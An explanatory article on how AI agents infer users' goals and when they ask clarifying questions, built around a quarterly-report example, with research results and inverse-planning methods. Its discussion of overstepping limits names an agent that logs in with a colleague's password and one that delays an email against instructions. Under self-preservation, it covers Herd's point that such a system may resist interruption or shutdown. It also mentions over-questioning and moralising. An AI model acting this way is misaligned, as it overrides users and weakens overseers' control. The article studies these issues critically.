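# Goal inference and clarification in assistants that plan and carry out tasks

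## Requests, goals and sub-tasks

Some AI assistants carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Researchers call such an assistant an agent. It consists of a language model connected to software tools that let it read files, query databases, run code and send messages for its user. To be useful, it has to work out what the user wants. Goal inference means estimating this from the user's words, actions and context. An assistant asks the user a clarifying question to settle what the user wants before it commits to an action.

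Suppose a manager writes to an assistant, "Prepare the quarterly report and send it to the team." A colleague of five years might need nothing more, but an assistant without that history would lack at least four facts. The company's quarters may follow the fiscal year or the calendar year. The figures could come from the sales system, which changes daily, or from the accounts that finance has closed. The report might be a slide deck or a two-page memo. And "the team" could be the six people who work for the manager or the forty on the department's mailing list.

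The request is what the user says or writes. The goal is the outcome the user wants, which the request may state only in part. The assistant divides the goal into sub-tasks, such as fetching the revenue figures or drawing a chart. A silent assumption is a guess that the assistant makes to fill a gap in the request without telling the user. For example, the assistant might take "quarter" to mean the calendar quarter because that is the more common meaning, and never mention the choice.

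People leave such details out, and often notice only when they see the result. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers using an agent that searches the literature and writes reports. They compared the first and last versions of 203 questions that the researchers had rephrased after reading an answer. In 176 of them, the last version added information: the scope of the question, such as a period or place (45% of the 176), precise technical terms (37%), or preferences about the answer (33%). The sample includes only rephrased questions, so it can't be used to estimate how often people omit such details.

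Wen and colleagues then removed the same sorts of details from benchmark questions and gave them to three research agents: DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. An agent could ask the user, state an assumption and continue, or continue with no sign of having noticed the gap. All three most often did the last. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Perhaps the agents noticed only the worst gaps. Also, the main purpose of stating an assumption is to let the user correct it, and no user was there to do so.

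### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

A request is ambiguous if it has several valid readings that lead to different results. The manager's request for a quarterly report is ambiguous because "quarterly" has two established meanings, and each leads to a complete report that somebody could want. A request is underspecified if, even with its context, it leaves out information needed to settle what to do. The same request is also underspecified because the manager didn't say where the figures should come from, and no reading of the words would settle that.

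Papers differ slightly on where to draw the line between ambiguous and underspecified requests. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a request ambiguous when it is unclear which problem the user means, and underspecified when the problem is clear but facts needed to solve it are missing. They add that ambiguity is easier to detect because the competing readings are present in the wording, whereas nothing in the wording marks a missing fact, and a model can fill in a value without asking or telling the user. That seems right for missing facts but is less convincing for a word like "quarterly", which looks clear to anyone who has only one of its meanings in mind.

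*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language, and underspecification as a property of language and context together. This fits the definitions above and implies that an ambiguous request is also underspecified unless the context makes clear which reading is meant. The same wording can therefore be underspecified in one office but not in another.

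Huang and Zhang's group uses a formal definition of underspecification. Ω is the set of all complete states of affairs consistent with what the assistant knows so far. *Y* is the thing to settle, and *Y*(ω) is its value in state ω. The assistant knows *Y* if *Y*(ω₁) = *Y*(ω₂) for every pair of states in Ω. Otherwise, the problem is underspecified.

Let *Y* be the months that the report has to cover, and suppose the request arrives on 5 November and concerns the last completed quarter. In a company whose fiscal year starts on 1 February, the fiscal reading gives August to October and the calendar reading gives July to September. If the assistant does not know which convention the manager follows, Ω contains both kinds of state and *Y* has two values. If the same request is made in a company whose fiscal year starts on 1 January, both readings give July to September, so *Y* has one value. The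 word "quarter" still has two meanings, but the assistant does not need to ask which one the manager intended to determine the months.

This test is all or nothing, which limits its use outside puzzles. It works for Huang and Zhang's group because they built problems with a known list of variables and rules. Office work has no such list, and the evidence is usually partial. If the manager's last four reports all cover fiscal quarters, the calendar reading becomes unlikely but stays in Ω. An assistant that asked about every possibility it could not strictly exclude would never start the report.

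### Four kinds of missing information

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark made by deleting details from well-specified tasks, sorts missing information into four kinds, which can help show where to look for gaps. The manager's request has four gaps, one of each kind.

| Kind | What the assistant does not know | In the report request |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | A slide deck or a two-page memo? |
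| Constraint | The limits, thresholds, periods or methods that apply | Which three months? |
| Input | Which data, file or system to use | The sales system or the closed accounts? |
| Context | The background needed to interpret the words | Who is "the team"? |

Pu and colleagues identified these kinds by studying how agents failed on 33 tasks in a simulated software company, and the kinds can overlap. The table lists the quarter as a constraint because it limits the data to a period, but it could equally be context, since "quarterly" is company jargon. The kinds are more useful as a checklist than for classification, because an assistant that has noticed the doubt about the quarter may still have overlooked the mailing list.

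### How an agent works through a task

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it, often called a harness, runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, facts about the working environment and the user's request, then sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured instruction such as "run this command". The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message instead of another call, which can take hundreds of calls.

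The model plans inside the same loop. Codex gives it a tool for writing down a plan and updating it as results come in. For the quarterly report, the model might list its sub-tasks, query the database for revenue, read the resulting table, find that one region is missing, query again, and so on until it calls the email tool. She and colleagues use "subtask" for a unit of work that a single tool call can do. The sub-tasks here are larger and usually take several calls each.

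Nothing in this loop makes the assistant go back and check what the user wanted. If the model puts July to September into its first database query, those dates stay in the prompt, and every later step is based on them.

An assistant can ask the user a question in two ways. As Bolin notes, the message that ends the loop may be a question. The assistant then stops, and the user's reply starts a new turn with the earlier conversation included in the prompt. The assistant can also ask through a tool. In Anthropic's kit for building agents on its Claude models, the model can call a tool named AskUserQuestion in the middle of its work. The application shows the question to the user, and execution pauses until the user answers. Each call can carry one to four questions with two to four options each, and a developer can add a box for free text. This format suits questions such as "Fiscal or calendar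 quarter?"

An agent cannot ask questions through this tool if the developer gives it a restricted list of tools that leaves this one out. The tool is also unavailable to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts to handle part of a job. A subagent that finds two plausible revenue tables can pick one or report the problem to the main agent, but it cannot use this tool to ask the manager.

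Anthropic's documentation distinguishes clarifying questions from permission requests, in which the application prompts the user to approve a particular tool call, such as deleting a file. Both pause the loop, and they are easy to confuse. A manager who clicks "allow" on an email has agreed to send it. That approval doesn't confirm that the attachment covers the right three months, since the manager may not have opened it.

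The details of the report job stay the same from here on. The assistant divides the job into 20 sub-tasks of 3 minutes each, which take an hour in total. "Quarterly" may mean the fiscal or the calendar quarter. The last sub-task is to send the email, which can't be undone.

### The wrong task done well and the right task done badly

An assistant asked to report a quarter's revenue can fail in two ways. It may write an accurate report on the wrong quarter, or it may choose the right quarter and add up the revenue incorrectly. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) formally defines both failures for one model instructing another, and the definitions also apply to a person instructing an assistant. The paper's example is the question "Who designed this building?" Someone who answers "an architect" has taken it as a question about professions, which is a different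 task, while someone who names the wrong architect has understood the task but failed at it.

If *r* is the probability that the assistant mistakes the request for a different task, and *c* is the probability that it fails at a task it has understood correctly, then the user gets the wanted outcome with probability (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*), ignoring lucky accidents. For example, a manager asks for a quarterly report that could mean either of two quarters. If the assistant picks one at random (*r* = 0.5) and gets one report in ten wrong even when it has the right quarter (*c* = 0.1), the manager gets the right report 45% of the time. Halving *c* raises that to 47.5%, while finding out which quarter the manager means raises it to 90%.

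*r* is hard to measure because nobody can see directly which task a model has taken on. Yang and colleagues asked models, in separate calls, to choose the description that matched a message, but they caution that this is only a stand-in, since offering the options may itself change how the model reads the message. A final score does not distinguish the two kinds of failure either. A grader who checks against what the manager wanted will fail both the report on the wrong quarter and the report with the wrong totals, while one who checks only that the totals add up and the email went out will pass the report on the wrong quarter.

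Experiments by Wen and colleagues show that agents can do the wrong task well. When the researchers removed the scope of a question or made its technical terms vaguer, the agents' reports covered much less of what the original question required. But in the two agents for which they could measure this, the share of citations that supported the attached claims did not fall significantly, so a reader checking the references would not have noticed the problem.

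*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents completed a task separately from whether they also kept to the rules on what they were allowed to do. It tested five models (two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.6, plus GLM-5.3) in four harnesses on 48 tasks, with full instructions and with parts of them made vague or removed, for a total of 20,160 runs. With full instructions, the agents completed the work in 77.0% of runs, and in 76.5% they both completed it and followed the rules. When the experimenters left out the rules, the agents completed the work in 77.5% of runs but followed the rules in none of those runs. This is little evidence of carelessness, since nobody had told the agents the rules, but it shows that completion rate is a poor measure of whether users got what they wanted. When the experimenters left out the goal, completion fell to 13.8%, partly because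 some agents stopped to ask questions and received no reply.

How much each failure contributes depends heavily on the kind of work. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled 170 failed runs by hand with the cause of the first error from which the agent did not recover. Two of the labels, planning from a misread goal and lacking information about the goal, account for 19 of the 39 failures in simulated retail customer service. They account for 4 of 44 in open-ended web and file tasks, where misread tool output was the largest cause. The retail runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the exact share is out of date. The contrast between the two kinds of work is more credible, because a customer who reveals things bit by bit gives an agent more chances to misjudge what is wanted than a written task does.

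All 170 runs had already failed a check, so they exclude any wrong report that passed. Records of real use have a similar gap. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 programming sessions but counts only the problems that developers corrected in the conversation, not those they worked around without comment. Any reader can find a wrong total in the quarterly report by adding up the column. If the totals are correct but the report covers the wrong period, July to September, the team has no reason to write back, and the manager may not look at the dates for weeks.

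## How far an assistant should go beyond the words of a request

The manager's request doesn't specify the period, data, format or recipients, so an assistant has to fill in some details before it can start. How much it should fill in depends partly on its authority. An assistant might guess correctly what would be best for the manager and still not be entitled to act on that guess. The assistant's builder can choose from roughly four policies.

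Following the literal words looks like the most cautious policy. The assistant takes "quarterly" in its most common sense, covers July to September, and emails the file to the mailing list with "team" in its name, which reaches forty people. This policy is appealing because it is predictable, and a manager who knows that the assistant adds nothing will learn to write fuller requests. But when a word has two literal meanings, even this assistant needs a rule for choosing between them, and that rule amounts to a guess about what people usually mean.

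An assistant can instead infer the intention and act on it without saying so. It finds that the last four reports were memos on fiscal quarters and went to six people, so it writes a memo on August to October and sends it to those six. This saves the manager effort if the inference is right, but if it is wrong, no one can tell from the email that the assistant guessed.

The assistant can also draw the same conclusions and check them with the manager: "August to October, from the closed accounts, as a two-page memo to your six direct reports. Shall I go ahead?" The manager can correct any of the four details in a few seconds if they are at the keyboard.

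The most ambitious policy is to serve the user's deeper interests, even when they conflict with the request. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to email out a sales report. The draft shows that sales fell by a fifth, and the assistant knows from the calendar that the manager has a promotion interview on Friday, so it holds the email until Monday. The delay may well be good for the manager, but it goes against the request.

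In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could try to satisfy, four of which apply here. Instructions are what a person tells the system to do, and intentions are what the person means by them. Preferences are what the person's choices reveal, or what the person would choose with better information and clearer reasoning. Interests are what is good for the person, whether or not the person wants it. The literal assistant aims to satisfy instructions, and the one that delays the email aims to satisfy interests. The other two aim to satisfy intentions and differ only in whether the manager can confirm the inference.

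This scheme has no separate policy for preferences, because an assistant can use them either to interpret an instruction or to overrule it. Four earlier memos are good evidence of what the manager means by "report". But if the manager has asked for slides this time, an assistant that sends a memo because of the earlier four is overruling the instruction.

### Literal genies and excessive genies

In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (July 2026), Schneier and Raghavan think users can't avoid the problem by writing better requests. They borrow an example from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told yes, can't find it, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. No request can list every such exclusion. People manage because a competent listener makes a reasonable guess "or else knows to ask for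 clarification".

Their proposed genie coefficient, a pun on the Gini coefficient economists use to measure inequality, would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what an AI agent did. They describe two faults that can cause this gap, sometimes in the same task. A Dionysus genie, named after the god who granted King Midas's wish, takes the request too literally. For example, it changes the user's phone number when asked to deal with spam calls. A golem genie pursues the right result but disregards the harm it does along the way. For example, it breaks into an airline's database to force a reservation on a sold-out flight.

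Asked for the quarterly report, a Dionysus genie might send the team last quarter's file again, since that is a quarterly report. A golem genie that found the closed accounts locked might log in with a finance colleague's password. The golem genie has read the request correctly but missed the limits that the manager took for granted. This mistake is easy to confuse with reading too much into a request.

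Schneier and Raghavan exclude plain errors, such as delivering second-quarter figures to someone who asked for the third quarter. They judge the remaining cases by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. This test works well for the stolen password but less well for the choice between two quarters, because an accountant and a salesperson could reasonably disagree. Asking may be the reasonable choice in such a case, but a score based only on the finished report would not show whether the assistant should have asked.

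One proposed test, which has no results yet, would give agents realistic tools in a walled-off copy of a real system, with a tempting misreading or shortcut built into each task. Testers would put the same request in several contexts where the right answer differs, and run the same model in several harnesses, since the harness determines how freely the model can act. The score would reflect an agent's worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would do. Under the proposal, testers must also count finished work, because a model could otherwise earn a perfect score by "drowning the user in clarifying questions".

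They also want users to answer for the plain intent of a request, and any betrayal of its reasonable meaning to count as the AI's misbehaviour. One reader, Chris Heinz, objected that a person who chooses an unreliable tool remains responsible for the outcome, as a construction company would be if it built a bridge from substandard steel. Heinz seems right about who should be liable, but a separate record of what the user asked for is still useful because somebody has to find out whether the request or the assistant caused the damage.

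### Do what I mean and check

In the AI alignment literature, the policy of inferring and then checking is called "do what I mean and check", and its best-known advocate is Seth Herd. Herd focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could reason and learn about any topic and act with great autonomy. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (Herd, 2025) compares training such a system to pursue human values directly with training it to follow the instructions of a particular person or group, the "principal".

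Herd prefers instructions for four reasons. Developers are already moving toward systems that follow them. Instructions leave the people who build the system in control. Those people can correct the system later, so they need not get everything right the first time. They can also instruct it to be honest and to help make its successors safe.

Following instructions literally would bring back the problem of the genie who grants a wish as worded rather than as meant, so Herd would add a standing instruction to do what the principal means and to check. Before carrying out a major request, the system would also predict the likely results. Herd has compared this to a good employee who, when first asked for some reports, repeats back which reports and which data before starting. The same employee does not arrange a month's leave for a boss who plainly needs a holiday, because the boss would want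 to make that decision.

Herd's 2025 post is mostly a list of what could go wrong:

1. A system trained to complete its latest instruction has a reason to resist interruption, since it can't finish the job if somebody stops it or changes its goal. In the office, this would be an assistant that carried on with the report after the manager wrote "stop". Herd suggests ranked standing orders: shut down when told to, stay open to new instructions, and only then carry out the current one. Herd admits that this resembles a "clumsy hack".
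2. The system has to know whose instructions count, detect impostors, and cope with principals who disagree or disappear. Training that stresses obedience may also make it easier for outsiders to misuse.
3. Principals can give foolish or malicious instructions, and the danger grows with the number of people who control such systems.
4. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems. A system with a memory can reason about how these aims fit together and keep its conclusions, so its interpretation of its own goals may drift in ways that are hard to predict.

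In the comments on Herd's post, one reader argued that "do what I mean" does not avoid the problem of teaching a machine human values, because a system has to know what people value to know what they mean. The reader added that a system that knew people's values perfectly and acted on them would be, for practical purposes, the same as one that had those values. Herd agreed that getting it perfectly right would take a perfect understanding, and that doing what people mean and having their values lie on a continuum. But Herd replied that following instructions is "much more fault-tolerant", because the principal can say more and the system can ask questions.

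Another reader pointed out that checking with the user does not protect other people whom the request might harm, so the system would have to weigh the consequences for them, which again requires understanding human values. Herd conceded that developers might mix the two aims. A third reader complained that the post skipped the main difficulty, that training may fail to produce the intended goal at all. Herd had deliberately set that problem aside because it applies to any aim. Herd still thinks instruction-following may be the best realistic option. Max Harms has proposed making openness to correction the system's only goal, and Herd thinks this would probably be better if developers could be persuaded to adopt it.

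The argument about fault tolerance is the important one for an assistant that writes reports, but its weakness is that an assistant asks only if it notices a doubt. The agents that Wen and colleagues tested usually gave no sign of noticing one. A builder can partly solve this by requiring a check at a fixed point, however certain the assistant is. For example, the check could come just before the email goes out, and it would have to state the dates.

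### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both take a middle position between silently inferring what a user wants and checking with the user. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which was written mostly by Amanda Askell, with substantial parts by Joe Carlsmith. *Claude's Constitution* says requests should be "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one is too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so making substantive edits is too liberal.

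Besides the user's immediate request, Anthropic's guidelines for Claude list four things for the model to attend to, and each has a counterpart in the report job. The first is the user's final goals. A programmer who wants one bug fixed wants the whole program to work, so Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" other bugs. By the same logic, an assistant that finds a mistake in last quarter's published figures would mention it without correcting it. The second is background standards, which users might not mention even if asked about their goals, such as keeping to the programming language already in use or to last quarter's layout. The other two are the user's autonomy and wellbeing.

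Askell and Carlsmith give their rule on asking in one sentence: "Claude should ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity." They warn against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, but they also list asking questions "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the behaviours that make the model annoying. They deliberately set no threshold for "genuine" or "necessary", since they generally prefer cultivated judgment to fixed rules. A builder who wants to know whether the doubt about the quarter justifies a question will therefore not find the answer in their guidance.

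They are more definite about disagreement. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that seems wrong, Claude can "voice its concerns but should nonetheless respect the wishes of the user". They also set a higher standard for what a model does on its own initiative than for what it is told to do. Together these suggest how the assistant should handle the report. If it thinks August's figures are unreliable, it should tell the manager before it sends anything, because afterwards the concern can only lead to a correction. If the manager still wants the report sent, the assistant should send it. Copying in the finance director on its own initiative would need a much better justification than sending the report as instructed.

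OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values, while staying faithful to those intentions and to human oversight. The first of the revised Spec's five values is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation and describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new section, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use earlier conversations and memories as evidence of what someone wants.

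An assistant should sometimes keep private the information it uses to work out what a user wants. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from the new Spec in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant, and the model should leave out the pregnancy that the user confided in another conversation. An assistant with access to the manager's calendar and messages would often face this situation. It could use a private note to work out which six people are "the team", but it should still keep the note out of the email.

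Two of the other values, as Newsroom America summarises them, bear on when an assistant should speak up. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, so picking a quarter without mentioning the choice fits badly with it. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, which gives the assistant a reason to raise a problem before the email goes to the team.

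These documents state aims. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to theirs, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports OpenAI's concession that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the updated text similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. The main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The same complaint applies to the two examples that Askell and Carlsmith use for literal and liberal readings; hardly anyone, for instance, would defend rewriting the essay.

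### When has the assistant clarified enough?

Checking seems to invite a regress, because the assistant has to interpret each answer too. The assistant proposes to use the closed accounts, and the manager agrees, but "closed" could mean closed at the end of the month or signed off by the auditors. If the assistant asks which, the reply may also be ambiguous. At some point it must decide that the request is clear enough, and it can misjudge what the manager would consider clear enough.

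The regress isn't fatal, because the assistant doesn't need certainty. It only needs to reduce the risk of doing the wrong task to a tolerable level, and each further question usually helps less than the last. In the earlier example, an assistant that picked a quarter at random produced the right report 45% of the time. If each exchange removes four fifths of the remaining risk of misreading, one question raises the 45% to 81%, two raise it to 88.2% and three to 89.6%. The third question adds less than 1.5 percentage points, though some risk of misreading remains. Many of the remaining doubts also don't affect the result. For example, if the month-end figures and the audited figures are identical, the assistant doesn't need to ask what "closed" means.

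A developer could also train a separate model on earlier jobs to rate whether a task description is clear and detailed enough. The assistant would write a detailed description of the task for the user to edit, and would start work once the user was satisfied and the description was rated detailed enough. Complaints about misunderstandings would become new training examples. These would cover only the misunderstandings that users notice, so the developer would also need people to read a sample of finished jobs.

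These answers are weaker for the kind of system that worries Herd. Learning from complaints assumes that an early mistake is survivable. If a single misread instruction could do irreparable damage, the system has to be right the first time it judges that everything is clear, and asking more questions can't guarantee that. In the report example, only the last step can't be undone, and a wrong email to six colleagues is embarrassing at worst.

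### Goals that form along the way

An assistant can infer a user's intention only if the user has one. The manager may never have thought about which quarter to use, and may discover a preference for the fiscal one only after seeing a chart that stops in September. Many of the rephrased questions that Wen and colleagues studied added preferences only after a first answer, and it is impossible to tell from the logs how many of those preferences the researchers asking the questions had from the start.

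If the manager hasn't yet formed an intention, the assistant has nothing to infer. Checking works better, but the assistant is then asking the manager to make a decision. It can help by explaining what depends on the choice: "The fiscal quarter matches your last four reports. The calendar quarter would match the industry figures." Following instructions also suits goals that change, since a later instruction can replace an earlier one. Herd's standing order to stay open to new instructions makes this explicit.

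A clarifying question can change the goal the assistant is trying to learn. A manager asked "fiscal or calendar?" will probably choose one and may never think of a rolling twelve months, which might have served the team better. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to protect people's ability to reach conclusions through their own reasoning, and Claude can do this in a small way by leaving room for an answer outside the listed options. That won't help a manager who has no view and picks the first option to save time.

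### Deeper interests and paternalism

A reader of Herd's post gave the example of someone who repeatedly tries and fails to quit smoking. Either the person doesn't really want to smoke and each cigarette is a mistake, or the person does want to smoke and the attempts to quit are a mistake or have some social cause. The behaviour is the same either way, so more observation may not show which interpretation is right. An assistant that acts on the person's "real" interests has to choose between them, and that choice is where paternalism begins. Another comment gave an extreme example, in which a system with enough initiative, when told to fetch coffee, might rearrange the user's life until the user slept better and no longer wanted any.

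Ignoring a user's interests altogether is also a mistake. An assistant that notices a serious error in a manager's figures but keeps quiet, because the manager only asked it to send the report, behaves much like a literal genie. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to care about users without overriding their decisions. If a user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it, but the user still decides what happens to the code. They accept reliance on the model where the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for working code doesn't need to be taught how to write it, unless they have said they want to learn. OpenAI similarly values human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

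The user's interests can therefore justify telling the user something, but they usually don't justify departing from the request. The assistant that knows about Friday's interview can mention that the report shows a fall in sales and ask whether the manager wants to add an explanation. It should not delay the email without asking. One could reasonably object that even this much concern is tiresome when it is constant, and Askell and Carlsmith list moralising and needless warnings among the faults they want Claude to avoid.

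The charge of paternalism applies only when the interests at stake are the user's own. If a manager's draft lists the salaries of named employees and is about to go to forty people, the assistant has reason to object for the employees' sake, even if the manager is happy to send it. Askell and Carlsmith compare the assistant in such conflicts to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect everybody else.

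## Inferring the goal from what the user says and does

An assistant can infer a user's goal from the user's actions as well as from the request. The manager, for example, also opens folders, edits files and rejects drafts. Researchers worked out how a program could use such behaviour decades before language models existed. Their later methods also produce a probability for each possible goal, which a builder can use to decide how sure the assistant should be.

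### The railway clerk

A traveller asks a station clerk when the Montreal train leaves, and the clerk answers "3:15 at gate 7", although the traveller never asked about the gate. James Allen and Raymond Perrault used this exchange in 1980 to explain plan recognition, inferring a person's plan from a few of their actions, and they count a question as an action. People who come to the clerk's window mostly want to board a train or meet one, and a question about a departure fits boarding. To board, the traveller must be at the right gate and may not know which one it is, so the clerk includes the gate number.

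A program that played the clerk worked on this principle. *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, a companion paper by Perrault and Allen from the same year, sets out its inference rules. One is that someone who wants to perform an action plausibly wants its effects. By chaining such rules, the program could infer from "Do you know when the train leaves?" that the speaker wanted to know the time, and from there that the speaker planned to travel. None of the rules guarantees a true conclusion, since a parent leaving a child at the station might ask the same question and want only a yes or no. The program therefore used rules of thumb to rate how plausible each interpretation was.

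Perrault and Allen also describe a shop clerk who hears "Where are the steaks?" and replies "How many do you want?" The clerk correctly infers that the customer wants steaks and decides to fetch them, but the customer may have meant to pick them out in person. Knowing the customer's plan wasn't enough for the clerk to know which parts of it to take over.

*Plan Recognition* (Kautz, 1997) distinguishes "intended" recognition, where the person acts so that the observer will understand, from "keyhole" recognition, where the person makes no such effort. The manager's request belongs to the first kind and the clicks mostly to the second. An assistant has to combine them, and probabilities give it a principled way to weigh a sentence against a click, which plausibility ratings do not.

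### Inverse planning

Planning starts from a goal and works out actions. Inverse planning starts from the actions and works out which goals would have made them sensible. The observer begins with a prior, which is a probability for each possible goal before seeing anything, and a model of how the user would act under each goal. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of goal *g* after the user takes action *a*:

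P(*g* | *a*) = P(*g*) × P(*a* | *g*) / Σ P(*g*′) × P(*a* | *g*′)

The sum runs over all the candidate goals. In the report job, suppose the fiscal and calendar readings each start with probability 0.5, and the manager then opens the ledger folder. Suppose also that a manager who wants the fiscal quarter would do that with probability 0.6, and one who wants the calendar quarter with probability 0.2. The products are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the posterior for fiscal is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

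The likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.2 have to come from somewhere. A common choice is to assume that the user is roughly rational and usually, though not always, takes the cheaper route to the goal:

P(*a* | *g*) = exp(−β*C*(*a*, *g*)) / Σ exp(−β*C*(*a*′, *g*))

Here *C*(*a*, *g*) is the expected cost of reaching *g* if the user starts with *a*, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and as β grows the user more often picks the action with the lowest expected cost.

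Suppose the manager can look in only two places, the ledger folder and the sales folder. With β = 1, the 0.6 corresponds to the ledger saving about 0.4 minutes under the fiscal reading, and the 0.2 corresponds to it wasting about 1.4 minutes under the calendar reading. With the same times, the same click raises the posterior for the fiscal reading to 0.92 if β is 2, but only to 0.62 if β is 0.5. So a large part of the assistant's confidence comes from an assumption about how carefully the manager clicks.

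The assistant can update the probabilities from words in the same way. If the manager writes "use the signed-off numbers", and that sentence is four times as likely if the goal is fiscal, the odds go from 3:1 to 12:1 and the posterior rises to 0.92. This multiplication is right only if the sentence provides evidence that the click didn't. If a manager closes the ledger folder by accident and reopens it, the second click provides almost no new evidence, but an assistant that multiplied by three again would go from 0.75 to 0.90.

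### Users who make mistakes

The formula with β treats mistakes as occasional slips by a user who knows the best route. Real mistakes often come from not thinking far enough ahead. A manager might open a template, fill in half of it, discover that it has no column for October, and start again elsewhere.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume instead that the user's planning is limited. Their model user searches for a plan up to a randomly drawn limit, carries out the partial plan found so far, and plans again when that ends or something unexpected happens. Their method, sequential inverse plan search, uses this model to infer the goal from the user's actions. It keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that predicted what the user just did. From time to time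 it drops unlikely guesses and copies better ones, and an optional step can bring back a goal it dropped too early. It extends a guessed plan only when the user's actions have caught up with it, which saves most of the computation.

In one test case, a player in a maze wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. Each key works only once, and the player uses the first key on the nearer door without collecting the others needed. The player can no longer reach the gem, but the method still infers that the blue gem is the goal, because a short-sighted plan to reach it explains the moves. Methods that assume every goal remains reachable have trouble with such cases.

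Across ten such mazes, six of them with detours or failures, the method's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average guesses of eight people. The correlation was 0.51 for a standard Bayesian method that models mistakes as random slips. The researchers called this small study a pilot, and they used more data to compare accuracy. In a simulated network-intrusion task, with three quarters of a player's moves visible, the method ranked the correct goal first out of 20 in 87% of cases. The standard method did so in 5% of cases, which is chance, because it couldn't finish its calculations in so large a problem. It reached 100% when the researchers gave it the players' routes in advance, so the new method's advantage came at least as much from computation as from modeling people better.

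### Combining an instruction with actions

The ledger click and the word "quarterly" might together settle the period, though neither does alone. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, or CLIPS. It assumes that the user has a joint plan in mind for both parties, carries out the user's half, and mentions a few important steps of the plan aloud. For each possible goal and the joint plan that would serve it, a language model estimates how likely the user's sentence would be as a summary of that plan. CLIPS multiplies this by the likelihood of the user's actions, then picks the assistant's action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals that are still possible.

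In a simulated household, the user puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The user doesn't say how many, but CLIPS infers the number from the plates and fetches three of each. In the maze game, a user asks for one red key while heading for a gem that requires two, and CLIPS brings both.

The researchers built 25 household problems and 30 maze problems with four possible gems. They also showed 100 people the maze scenes and asked which gems the player might want and how the assistant should help. The table gives the maze results. Precision is the share of the assistant's chosen actions that were right, and recall is the share of the right actions that it chose.

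| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal reading, most efficient route | – | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

A random guess among the four gems has a 0.25 chance of being right, so the assistant learned very little from the player's movements alone. Combining them with the instruction raised the probability it gave the true gem from 0.55 to 0.74. In the household setting, the probability of the true goal was 0.37 from the instruction alone, 0.25 from actions alone and 0.63 from both. The other methods' plans for reaching the user's goal were 1.26 to 1.68 times as long as those of CLIPS.

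CLIPS had advantages that an office assistant would lack. It had an exact model of the maze and a complete list of goals, and the simulated user it helped followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. The experiments show that combining the two sources of evidence works when the model of the user is about right.

### The assistant's own actions are not evidence

An assistant that works alongside a user should not look for the goal that best explains both its own actions and the user's, although an outside observer should. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that hasn't moved yet. If it treats its own inaction as part of the joint plan, it will conclude that the user must want something that requires no help.

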